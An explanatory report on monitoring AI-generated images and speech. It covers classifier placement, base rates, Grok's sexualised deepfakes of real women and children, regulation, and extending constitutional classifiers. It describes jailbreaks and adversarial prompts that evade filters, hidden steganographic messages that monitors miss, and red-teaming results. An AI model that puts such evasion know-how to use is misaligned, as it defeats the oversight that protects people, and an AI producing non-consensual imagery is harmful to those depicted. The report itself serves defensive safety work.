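# Overseeing AI systems that produce images, audio and video

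## What changes when a monitor must judge pictures and sound instead of text?

An output monitor is an automated system that inspects what an AI model produces and can block, flag or interrupt it. Chatbot companies put these monitors between the model and the user, mainly to stop output that breaks their content policies. Most of the monitors read text, whether the user's prompt, the model's answer or the reasoning the model writes before answering. These include constitutional classifiers, which are trained largely on synthetic examples based on a written list of allowed and disallowed content. Chat products now also generate pictures and hold spoken conversations. OpenAI says its image tools produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, as The Next Web reported in September 2026.

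Suppose a user asks for advice on shoplifting and the model complies. If the answer is written, a text monitor receives everything the user does. If the model instead draws a labelled diagram and sends it with a line such as "Here is your diagram", the monitor receives only the request and that line. Optical character recognition (OCR) can convert the labels from pixels to text, but it doesn't capture the arrows and layout, which may carry half of the advice. If the answer is spoken, automatic speech recognition (ASR) can produce a transcript close to the written version. However, the transcript omits the tone of voice, and the user may hear the start of the answer before the model has finished generating it.

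The moderation model that OpenAI offers free to outside developers accepts text and images but not audio, and its "illicit" category works only on text. That category covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, and OpenAI's example is "how to shoplift". An image sent without text scores 0 in this category, even if it is a diagram giving the same advice, because the model doesn't check it. A separate field in the result lists the input types behind each score, but a developer who logs only the scores would miss it. OpenAI runs stronger image checks inside its own products.

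### Depictions, information and hidden messages

An overseer may want a monitor to catch forbidden depictions or sounds, dangerous information, or hidden messages. A monitor that does well on one may be useless for another.

A forbidden depiction is harmful because of what it shows or sounds like, as with gore, sexual imagery or an imitation of a real person's voice. People can usually judge this by looking or listening, though they disagree about borderline cases. In *FlowGuard*, a study of detectors for unsafe images, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had a model label the training images and people label the test images, and they acknowledge that the model and the people may have applied different standards.

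Dangerous information is harder to spot in pictures, because an infographic about making a toxin can look like an ordinary school laboratory poster. The judge has to read it and know whether it is right. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), testers asked the model for images that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert reviewed the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert found the images accurate enough to be potentially helpful. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a test of the successor model that used biology and cybersecurity exam questions OpenAI already used for language models. Testers had the image model draw its working and its answer, then graded only the final answer. Keeping the questions the same whether a model writes or draws is a sensible way to separate the information from its form.

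A picture that neither shows nor teaches anything objectionable may still contain a hidden message. Hiding messages this way is called steganography. Ordinary-looking pictures can carry signals that people cannot see. For example, OpenAI adds Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to pictures so that software can later recognise their origin. A monitor cannot find such a signal by studying more closely what the picture depicts. It would have to look for statistical traces or try to extract the message.

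### How models make pictures and speech

Two methods dominate image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, developers mix random noise into a picture step by step until only noise is left, and the model learns to predict what they added. If x₀ is the clean picture and ε the noise, the picture after t steps is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ shrinks from almost 1 towards 0 as t grows. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time while the prompt steers it; Yang and colleagues use 50 steps. Modern systems mostly do this on a latent, a compressed array of numbers, and a decoder expands the latent into pixels at the end. Halfway through, then, a monitor finds no half-painted picture, only a noisy, compressed version of the whole canvas.

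The other method, autoregressive generation, produces one token (a small unit of data) after another, as a language model does with words. Each token stands for a patch of the picture, and a decoder then turns the full sequence into pixels. *Thinking with Generated Images* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that represents each picture with 1,024 tokens, placed in the same sequence as its words. Developers can also combine the methods. The best guess in the newsletter Interconnects is that OpenAI's GPT-4o drafts a picture patch by patch and a diffusion model then finishes it.

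Speech works in a similar way, but with an extra stage. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a design in which a component called the Thinker writes text, a second called the Talker produces sound tokens, and a decoder turns each token into 80 milliseconds of audio. Another common design alternates between short runs of text and speech. *STITCH* (2025) describes one model that repeatedly writes 13 text tokens and then 26 speech tokens. In both designs the text comes first and the speech follows it closely, though the Thinker–Talker design can introduce slight differences. The Qwen Team deliberately left a gap between the Thinker and the Talker where a safety filter can change the text before anyone hears it. A filter there can't check loudness, rhythm or emotion, because the Talker adds them afterwards.

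The monitor's task also depends on whether the same model handles both text and images. ChatGPT used to generate images by sending a written prompt to DALL·E, a separate diffusion model, and a monitor could read that prompt. In March 2025 OpenAI introduced image generation inside GPT-4o itself, which uses one neural network to process all inputs and outputs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) advertises that the model can draw on the whole chat and on uploaded images when it makes a picture, so a single line of prompt may reveal little about the result.

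The two arrangements are not clearly separate, however. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) still describes a call to an image generation tool, followed by a check on the prompt. A single model also has advantages for control. Interconnects argues that the old gap between the rewritten prompt and the generator made content violations much harder to pin down.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

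Four numbers describe how well a monitor works. The counts below are invented, for a monitor that checks 10,000 outputs.

| | Violative | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of violative outputs that the monitor catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are violative, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. The base rate is the share of all outputs in real use that are violative, here 1%.

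The poor precision comes from the base rate. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

On a test set where half the items violate policy, 95% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. If only one output in a thousand violates policy, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. At 3 billion pictures a week, nearly all of them acceptable, a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 150 million wrong flags a week.

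Recall alone can be just as misleading. Yang and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf image classifier on pictures at step 20 of 50. It flagged every picture, so its recall was 100%, but its precision was about 50% because only about half of the pictures contained violations. A useful monitor balances missed violations against false alarms. OpenAI's classifier for uploaded photographs of children had a recall of 97% and a precision of 80% in a test on almost 4,000 images, and OpenAI had tuned it to count doubtful cases as children.

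### Where a monitor can stand

Checking the prompt can save the most computation, because a refusal at that point avoids generating the image at all. But a prompt check can only predict what the image will show. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on requests for nudity and violence, with every detector set to a false-positive rate of 5%. The three that worked from the prompt caught on average between 25% and 43% of the unsafe requests, depending on the detector and the generator. Many of those requests came from collections of prompts that attackers had designed to evade filters, so detection rates would probably be higher on ordinary traffic. The weakest of the three, a plain text classifier, also wrongly flagged 38% of a set of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

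A monitor can learn more when a model writes out its reasoning. A chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts, and monitorability is how well an overseer can predict safety-relevant behaviour from what it can observe, such as a CoT. In *Chain-of-Image Generation*, Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2025) name two conditions for monitorability: an observer must be able to read the steps, and the steps must really shape the result. They test the second by altering one step, say from a red bowl to a blue one, and checking whether the bowl is blue in the final picture. The steps of a plain image generator shape the picture, but an observer can read little in them. Diffusion refines the whole image at once, and in patch-by-patch generation an observer often cannot tell whether a patch belongs to an object or to the background. Some newer models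 reason at length but draw intermediate images as they go. A monitor that reads only the words misses those images, and Chern and colleagues note that describing visual content in words usually loses something.

A provider with access to the model's internals can monitor its activations, the numbers passed between its layers. Many diffusion systems run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and use the difference between the two outputs to steer the picture. Li and colleagues recorded that difference at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and fed a summary of it to a simple linear classifier. On average, the classifier caught 92% to 96% of unsafe requests, depending on the generator, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Stopping at step 15 saved 61% to 72% of the generation time.

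These results are strong, but the task was narrow. Each generator and each concept needed its own detector, and the only concepts were nudity and violence. It is unknown whether a dangerous instruction in a diagram's labels leaves an equally clear trace by step 15. A monitor could check a comparable stage in speech models. *XBot-Omni* (2026), a system for robots, makes the speech component's internal states available before any sound exists, though it uses them to coordinate the robot's actions and not for safety.

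Partly finished output is hard to judge. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the clean picture from a half-finished latent, decodes it and runs ordinary safety checkers on the preview. *InGuard* (2026) skips the decoding and trains a detector on the latents themselves, which differ so much from photographs that standard image networks must first be adapted. Yang and colleagues use a decoder that needs very little compute and produces a preview 128 pixels wide. At step 20, their purpose-trained classifier was right on 86% to 91% of pictures from the five generators in its training data and on 74% to 89% from four others. On two of those four, it missed about a third of the pictures that violated policy. A preview of that size can show a body or a wound but has little room for legible labels, so the method is far better suited to detecting forbidden depictions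 than dangerous information.

In live speech, a monitor that acts before the user has heard everything must judge unfinished output. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run during the conversation, after which the system can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The key measure is the exposure window, which is how long a user sees or hears violative output before the monitor stops it. OpenAI's general moderation model cannot check a streamed answer partway through, because its scores arrive only once the full output is available. Models can produce speech faster than people listen to it, so a monitor could in principle check audio that is waiting to play. By the Qwen Team's figures, a single conversation needs a little under half a second of computing for each second of sound.

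Only the finished output contains everything the user will receive, including anything the generator added unasked. A provider can hold back a still picture until it has been checked, but this means fully generating even the pictures it then blocks. Having the full output does not help a monitor that cannot interpret it. A nudity classifier will pass a flawless diagram of a weapon, and a monitor that reads every label will still pass a hidden message.

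Review after delivery is too late to keep the output from the first user, but it can consider much more material. OpenAI runs advanced reasoning models over past conversations to look for biological misuse, alongside human reviewers, and suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern. A series of image requests may form such a pattern even if each picture looked acceptable alone. Suspending the account does not delete the copies the user already has.

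## How are generated images filtered today?

ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has safeguards before and after the image generator runs. If a user uploads a colleague's holiday photograph and asks for a version without clothes, a language model first compares the request with OpenAI's content policies. If it finds a violation, the system refuses the request before it reaches the generator.

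A vaguer request might pass that check and go on to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, a multimodal model (one that takes in both text and pictures) trained to judge what a user intends and what the policies allow. It examines all the text and pictures together before they reach the generator. This matters for edits, because a beach photograph and a request for different clothes can each be harmless while the combination is not. If the model finds a violation, generation doesn't start. Otherwise the generator makes the picture, and the same model examines the result before the user sees it. Using one model at both points has a drawback that OpenAI doesn't discuss, which is that the model may repeat on the edited photograph any mistake it made on the uploaded one.

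The safety reasoning model judges biological risks by a policy adapted to images. After an image is delivered, the model's findings feed into the offline review, which can lead OpenAI to suspend an account. OpenAI also filters earlier, using classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data.

### How often unsafe pictures get through

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce violations in every category it tracks. Each prompt could end in a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The table gives results for Sunburst, one of the two models behind the product. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of prompts blocked among those that didn't end in a safe picture.

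| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Blocked, out of blocked and shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
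| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

Flare, the other model, let unsafe pictures through for 1.41% of prompts, compared with 1.64% for the older ChatGPT Images 2.0. The counts are too small for any of the differences in unsafe pictures shown to be statistically significant, overall or in any category, so the apparent progress could be due to chance. For example, the sexual-content percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which Images 2.0 would have let through four unsafe pictures, Flare two and Sunburst one.

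Other changes are better supported. The share of prompts that produced safe pictures rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, while blocks fell. OpenAI marks 12 of its 60 comparisons as significant without correcting for the number of tests, and chance alone would produce about three. The new generators may produce unsafe pictures less often, or the filters may have stopped blocking some requests that would have produced safe pictures. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

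Some categories rely on blocking far more than others. About 89% of prompts for sexual content were blocked and only 10% produced a safe picture, while 9% of prompts for political content were blocked and 90% produced a safe picture. Few unsafe pictures got through in either category. Without blocking, up to 90% of the sexual prompts could produce an unsafe picture, compared with up to 10% of the political ones. These are upper limits because OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts were blocked before a picture was generated, and some of those might have produced something harmless. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the political prompts so often produced safe pictures. The generator may avoid unsafe political content, or the prompts may have been less effective.

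The system performs worst on wrongdoing, both violent and nonviolent. The percentages fit a test of 245 prompts in which the system blocked 25 and let through seven unsafe pictures. For sexual content, the equivalent counts are 172 blocked and one let through. One plausible reason is that help with a crime is harder to spot in a picture than nudity, but this is a guess because OpenAI doesn't describe the pictures that got through.

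OpenAI lists some limitations. An automated system labelled which pictures were unsafe, and its labels may contain errors. If it has the same blind spots as the monitor, it will undercount the monitor's failures. Sample sizes also vary by category. The perfect result for extremism is based on only 39 prompts, and a system with a true failure rate of 7% would still get every one right about 6% of the time. The findings apply only to this fixed set of prompts and the configurations OpenAI tested.

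The published results also cover only prompts designed to cause violations, so they give no false-positive rate. They provide little information about persistent users. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 42% of the time. One person's attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. But the possibility of success through repeated attempts makes account enforcement important, because 49 blocked requests form a conspicuous pattern even if the fiftieth gets through.

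### Models that run without a provider

A provider can enforce these checks only on its own servers. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and users can then leave out any separate filter. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is the best-known early example. Its developers supplied a safety checker that compared each finished picture with a fixed list of concepts and replaced any match with a black image. The list concentrated on sexual content and did not cover violence, and users who ran the model themselves could switch the checker off.

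Developers can instead try to build safety into the model, for example by removing explicit pictures from the training data. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, measured how much protection five open models provide without a separate filter. They used a language model to turn news captions into prompts for five kinds of harmful picture. Eight people then rated a sample of 1,500 pictures, with at least four ratings per picture. The researchers counted a picture as unsafe even if its average rating was only "mild".

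Gore prompts produced violent pictures 89.2% of the time. The rates were lower for sexual content (47.6%), hate speech (46.0%), harmful stereotypes (43.6%) and self-harm (34.5%). Self-harm prompts often produced other kinds of violence, and 71.9% of the pictures they produced contained some violent content. The original news captions served as a control, and at least 96.8% of the pictures made from them were safe on each measure.

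Two of the five models are community versions whose makers advertise their ability to produce sexual content, and these models produced it for 54% and 50% of the sexual prompts. FLUX.1-dev, a standard release, produced it for 66%. Each of these figures is based on only 50 pictures, so the order could easily change in a larger sample. Still, the standard releases offered no dependable protection. Even the most restrained of them, Stable Diffusion XL, produced sexual content for 32% of the sexual prompts and violence for 74% of the gore prompts.

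### What moderation tools miss

A social network or website that receives such pictures has to rely on its own monitor. Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran three widely available tools on the rated pictures: OpenAI's moderation model for outside developers, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. These are not the filters inside the companies' own image products, so the results can't be used to rank ChatGPT against its competitors. The table lists recall first, then precision.

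| Harm | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% |
| Violence and gore | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 31.7% / 9.9% |

OpenAI's tool missed about 70% of the sexual pictures and 85% of the self-harm pictures, in large part because of where the researchers set the threshold. Each tool gives a picture a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a flag. OpenAI's tool scored a randomly chosen sexual picture higher than a randomly chosen picture without sexual content 92% of the time, and the equivalent figure for self-harm was 95%. It therefore often ranked the pictures correctly but gave the harmful ones scores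 below 0.5. A platform could catch more harmful pictures by lowering the threshold, but it would also flag more harmless ones.

Rekognition caught more than twice as many sexual pictures as OpenAI's tool, but its precision would probably be much lower on most platforms than in this test. About 12% of the rated pictures contained sexual content, a far higher share than most platforms would see, and the published figures imply that Rekognition wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. On a platform where 1% of pictures contained sexual content, the same error rates would reduce its precision from 65% to about 12%. The precision of OpenAI's tool would fall to about 80%, although that estimate depends on roughly one false alarm in the whole sample.

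Changing the threshold would not help with stereotypes, because all three tools ranked pictures no better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma have no category for stereotypes or hate speech. For these harms the researchers used the highest score in any category, so a bloody picture with no hateful content could count as a false alarm for hate speech. Even so, a platform relying on one of these general tools would either miss most of this material or wrongly flag many other pictures.

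Some obviously harmful pictures escaped all three tools, including hateful scenes with recognisable references to hate groups and clear depictions of self-injury. A monitor may also miss part of a picture's meaning when generated text in it, such as a slogan, is misspelt, distorted or at an odd angle. Other cases were hard for people too. The raters disagreed about a rally with British flags, where any hateful meaning depended on the rest of the scene. All eight raters came from a Greek cultural background, and people elsewhere might judge stereotypes differently.

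A tool's recall can also vary with the generator. On a larger set of pictures made from the sexual prompts, OpenAI's tool flagged 45.8% of those from AbsoluteReality, one of the community models, and only 10.4% of those from FLUX.1-dev. The human raters ranked the two generators the other way, finding more sexual content in the FLUX.1-dev sample, though its pictures may have been milder. The discrepancy matters because FLUX.1-dev's pictures are also more convincing. Raters judged 30.9% of its harmful pictures clearly realistic, against 1.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

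### The Grok episode

Weak filtering had serious consequences in the winter of 2025–26. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on its own site and through the social network X. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes what happened. In July 2025 xAI introduced an image model that better preserved people's faces when editing photographs. On 23 and 24 December it added a button that let X users edit pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Within days, users were making sexualised pictures of real women and children. Anything Grok's account posted in a public thread was public by default.

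X and xAI told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round their safeguards with innocent-sounding requests. Such requests could get past a check on the prompt, but they don't explain why so many finished pictures got through, because a picture of an undressed person looks the same whatever the user typed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the company removed its guardrails or never built them, and cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

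Nobody knows exactly how many such pictures Grok made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised pictures between 29 December and 8 January, more than 23,000 of them showing children. The commissioner took no position on the number. X reported that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. When the commissioner asked for a breakdown of harmful deepfakes from the standalone Grok app and site, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to produce one. A company that can't identify which outputs break its rules can't calculate its monitor's recall. OpenAI's adversarial test doesn't count violations in real use either, but it does give an estimate of how often the filters fail.

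The episode also shows the limits of nudity detection. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be acceptable if she posed for it and abusive if someone made it from her work photograph. A monitor can compare the upload with the result and detect that the edit removed clothing, but it can't tell from the images whether the person agreed. X and xAI had no process for obtaining consent and argued that users were responsible for what they made. The commissioner disagreed and found that the companies needed express consent from the people depicted. In practice, a provider that can't verify consent would have to block all sexualised edits of real people.

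Restrictions on Grok seem to have had some effect. The research group AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 pictures that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, and over half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. Minimal clothing is only a rough proxy for abuse, so the fall doesn't measure how much abuse remained. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, noted on 15 January that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

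In June the Canadian commissioner found that the companies had added several layers of safeguards but had not shown that these worked. The same month, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's site. Some may predate the new restrictions, but filtering new images does not remove those already online.

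### What regulators did

Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X submitted a risk assessment before it added Grok's functions to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

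Neither investigation had produced a decision by early December 2026. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, records that Ofcom found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction in February, leaving X as the subject of the case. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to focus on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The Canadian commissioner can't impose fines and used the case to call for that power.

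Since 2 December 2026, EU law has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate pictures or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban covers specialised "nudification" apps and also systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such pictures, as *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reported when negotiators reached a provisional deal in May. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

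A duty to filter makes sense for a general image generator whose provider wants to operate legally, but it does less against a service that exists to produce the banned images. NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU as the ban took effect. The European Commission has therefore turned to the companies that lead users to these services, announcing in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent the spread of such apps. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the old ones.

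### What labels of origin add

Some safeguards record where a picture came from instead of judging what it shows. OpenAI attaches metadata to its pictures using C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of which tool made or edited a picture. Anyone with suitable software can read the record and check the signature. But the record is separate from the pixels, so many ordinary operations, such as taking a screenshot, produce a copy without it.

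The SynthID watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can remain when the metadata is gone. Metadata complements the watermark because it can hold a detailed history. OpenAI adds SynthID in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex and in the service it sells to developers. Since 2 August, EU law has required providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and deepfakes need a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

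Labels can help a newspaper check whether a photograph of an explosion is real, or help an investigator trace a deepfake to the tool that made it, but they don't show whether a picture is acceptable. A generated bouquet and a generated nude of a schoolteacher can carry the same watermark, and a camera's photograph of real abuse carries none. A label may persuade viewers that the nude is fake, but the teacher is still humiliated. When the nudification ban began, the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that being transparent about such pictures was "not nearly enough".

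A platform could still combine the two kinds of check, for example by examining pictures of real people more strictly when a watermark shows that AI made them. That would work only for generators that add a watermark, and anyone running an open model can leave it out. For unmarked pictures, a platform has to estimate the origin from traces in the pixels, and explicit content can make this harder. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested a detector called SPAI, which had been trained without explicit pictures. The average probability it gave of a picture being AI-made was 88% for safe generated pictures and 80% for the most extreme ones. After further training on pictures from social media, including explicit ones, its average rose to 97% for the most extreme pictures but fell to 81% for safe ones.

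## Can constitutional classifiers and other text monitors be extended to images and audio?

Image filters work best on depictions such as nudity and gore. Constitutional classifiers were designed to block dangerous information in text, above all help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed them to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse. Its researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with most of them.

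### How a written policy becomes a classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call their written list of allowed and disallowed content a constitution. Their chemical-weapons constitution, for example, disallows advice on purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. They found the list of permitted topics essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

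A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then turns the constitution into training data by writing questions on every topic it covers, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and adding known jailbreak techniques, then mix in ordinary harmless conversations. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the constitution and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

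Two language models learn from this data. The input classifier judges the prompt, and the output classifier judges the answer while it streams to the user. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. By the end of training, the estimate after token k is the highest one so far:

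pₖ = max { σ(z₁), …, σ(zₖ) }

where zⱼ is the classifier's raw score after token j and σ converts it to a probability. The maximum suits streaming because the system can't take back a decision to stop.

A monitor can correctly block an output but do so too late. In a test on about 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of attempts the text a user would have seen before the block was already harmful.

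To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues paid red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. No submitted jailbreak got the model to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which would make a commercial chatbot unusable.

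A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. By Anthropic's figures, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Those jailbreaks came from an automated test. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on an earlier version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

### What the 2026 version changed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did more red-teaming of the older design. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries, counting an attack as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Some attacks worked because the output classifier checked only the answer, which looked harmless without the request. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to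 it.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older design. To reduce this, the researchers used a less compute-intensive classifier to screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage wastes some computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

In the final system the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the activations Claude produces anyway. At each token it calculates

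score = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and w and b are numbers learned in training. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion. During training they average the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm.

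The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and blocking then depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade, in which a probe sends uncertain cases to a language model.

| System | Computing cost relative to older design | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack queries | Real traffic refused |
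|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* has much lower overhead than the older design, at roughly 1% when it guards Claude Opus 4. The paper also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the researchers' rebuild of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that fall seems to have come from changes other than the new design.

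The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last row is based on one serious weakness found in 198,000 queries. If the oldest and newest systems were equally robust, the newest would still do this well by luck about 15% of the time. The red teamers also worked with different rewards and some different questions. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

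A low average refusal rate can also hide a problem in one subject. People with everyday questions about matters such as lab results had been triggering "fallbacks", in which the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

### Anthropic's position on other media

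Neither of Anthropic's papers discusses how to monitor generated pictures or sound, probably because Claude doesn't generate photographs, illustrations or similar pictures. A model report that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 October lists the output of the Claude 5.5 models as text, "including text-based artifacts, and diagrams". Images come up in the two papers only as one way red teamers tried to deliver forbidden requests.

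Anthropic's *Can Claude produce images?* explains that Claude builds its diagrams in HTML and SVG code. A text classifier can therefore take the whole diagram as input, though it has to work out from coordinates which label belongs to which arrow. In October, Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) introduced a trial version of Claude Motion, a tool for animated explainers. The same would apply to these animations if Claude writes them as code.

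### Which parts carry over

The written policy is the easiest part to extend. A rule against explaining how to purify a restricted chemical can cover a paragraph, a labelled diagram or a spoken lecture. Developers would have to add harms to the policy that text rarely causes, such as a realistic nude of an identifiable person or an imitation of someone's voice. They would also need a detailed list of permitted pictures, because a monitor trained to block dangerous infographics may otherwise block school laboratory posters.

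Synthetic training data is much harder to produce. To follow Anthropic's recipe, a developer would have to use an image generator without safeguards to make thousands of pictures that break the policy. Making sexual images of children would be a crime in many countries, even to train a filter. A clear and accurate visual guide to making a weapon would be dangerous to keep, although developers of text classifiers already face that problem with written examples.

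The labels are also less reliable. A language model without refusal training will usually write the harmful answer a developer asks for, but image generators often draw something other than what the prompt describes. For example, a developer who used the prompts to label the pictures in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' self-harm test would mislabel most of them. A person or a model has to check each picture, and if a model does it, the new classifier may learn that model's mistakes.

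Varying the examples can also make their labels wrong. Cropping a picture may remove the part that broke the policy, and shrinking it may make the writing illegible, whereas a good translation preserves a sentence's meaning. One cheaper option is to start from existing text examples and have software read them aloud or lay them out as posters. This gives a developer plenty of labelled data, but only for harm that can be expressed in words.

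Token-by-token scoring has no direct counterpart in diffusion. A language model's earlier tokens stay fixed as it writes, but a diffusion model changes the whole picture at every step, so no part is final until the end. A monitor can score the noisy intermediate versions, but a shape that looks like a wound at step 15 may turn out to be a scarf. If the monitor kept the highest score so far, as Anthropic's does, it would still block the harmless final image because of the earlier score.

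Losing this feature matters little for still images, because a provider can hold them back until they are complete. A speech monitor could score each new stretch of audio as it arrives, but it would have the same problem of blocking output too late.

The exchange classifier's main idea is, if anything, more useful for pictures than for text, and OpenAI's safety reasoning model already applies it to uploads and requests. The cascade also suits any medium. If a quick first check escalated 5.5% of pictures, as Anthropic's probe does with text, a service that makes 3 billion pictures a week would send 165 million of them to a slower, better classifier.

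Probes require access to the generator's activations, so a social network that receives only finished pictures can't use them. If a language model writes a prompt for a separate image generator, a probe on the language model can pick up signs of a harmful request but can't detect what the generator adds.

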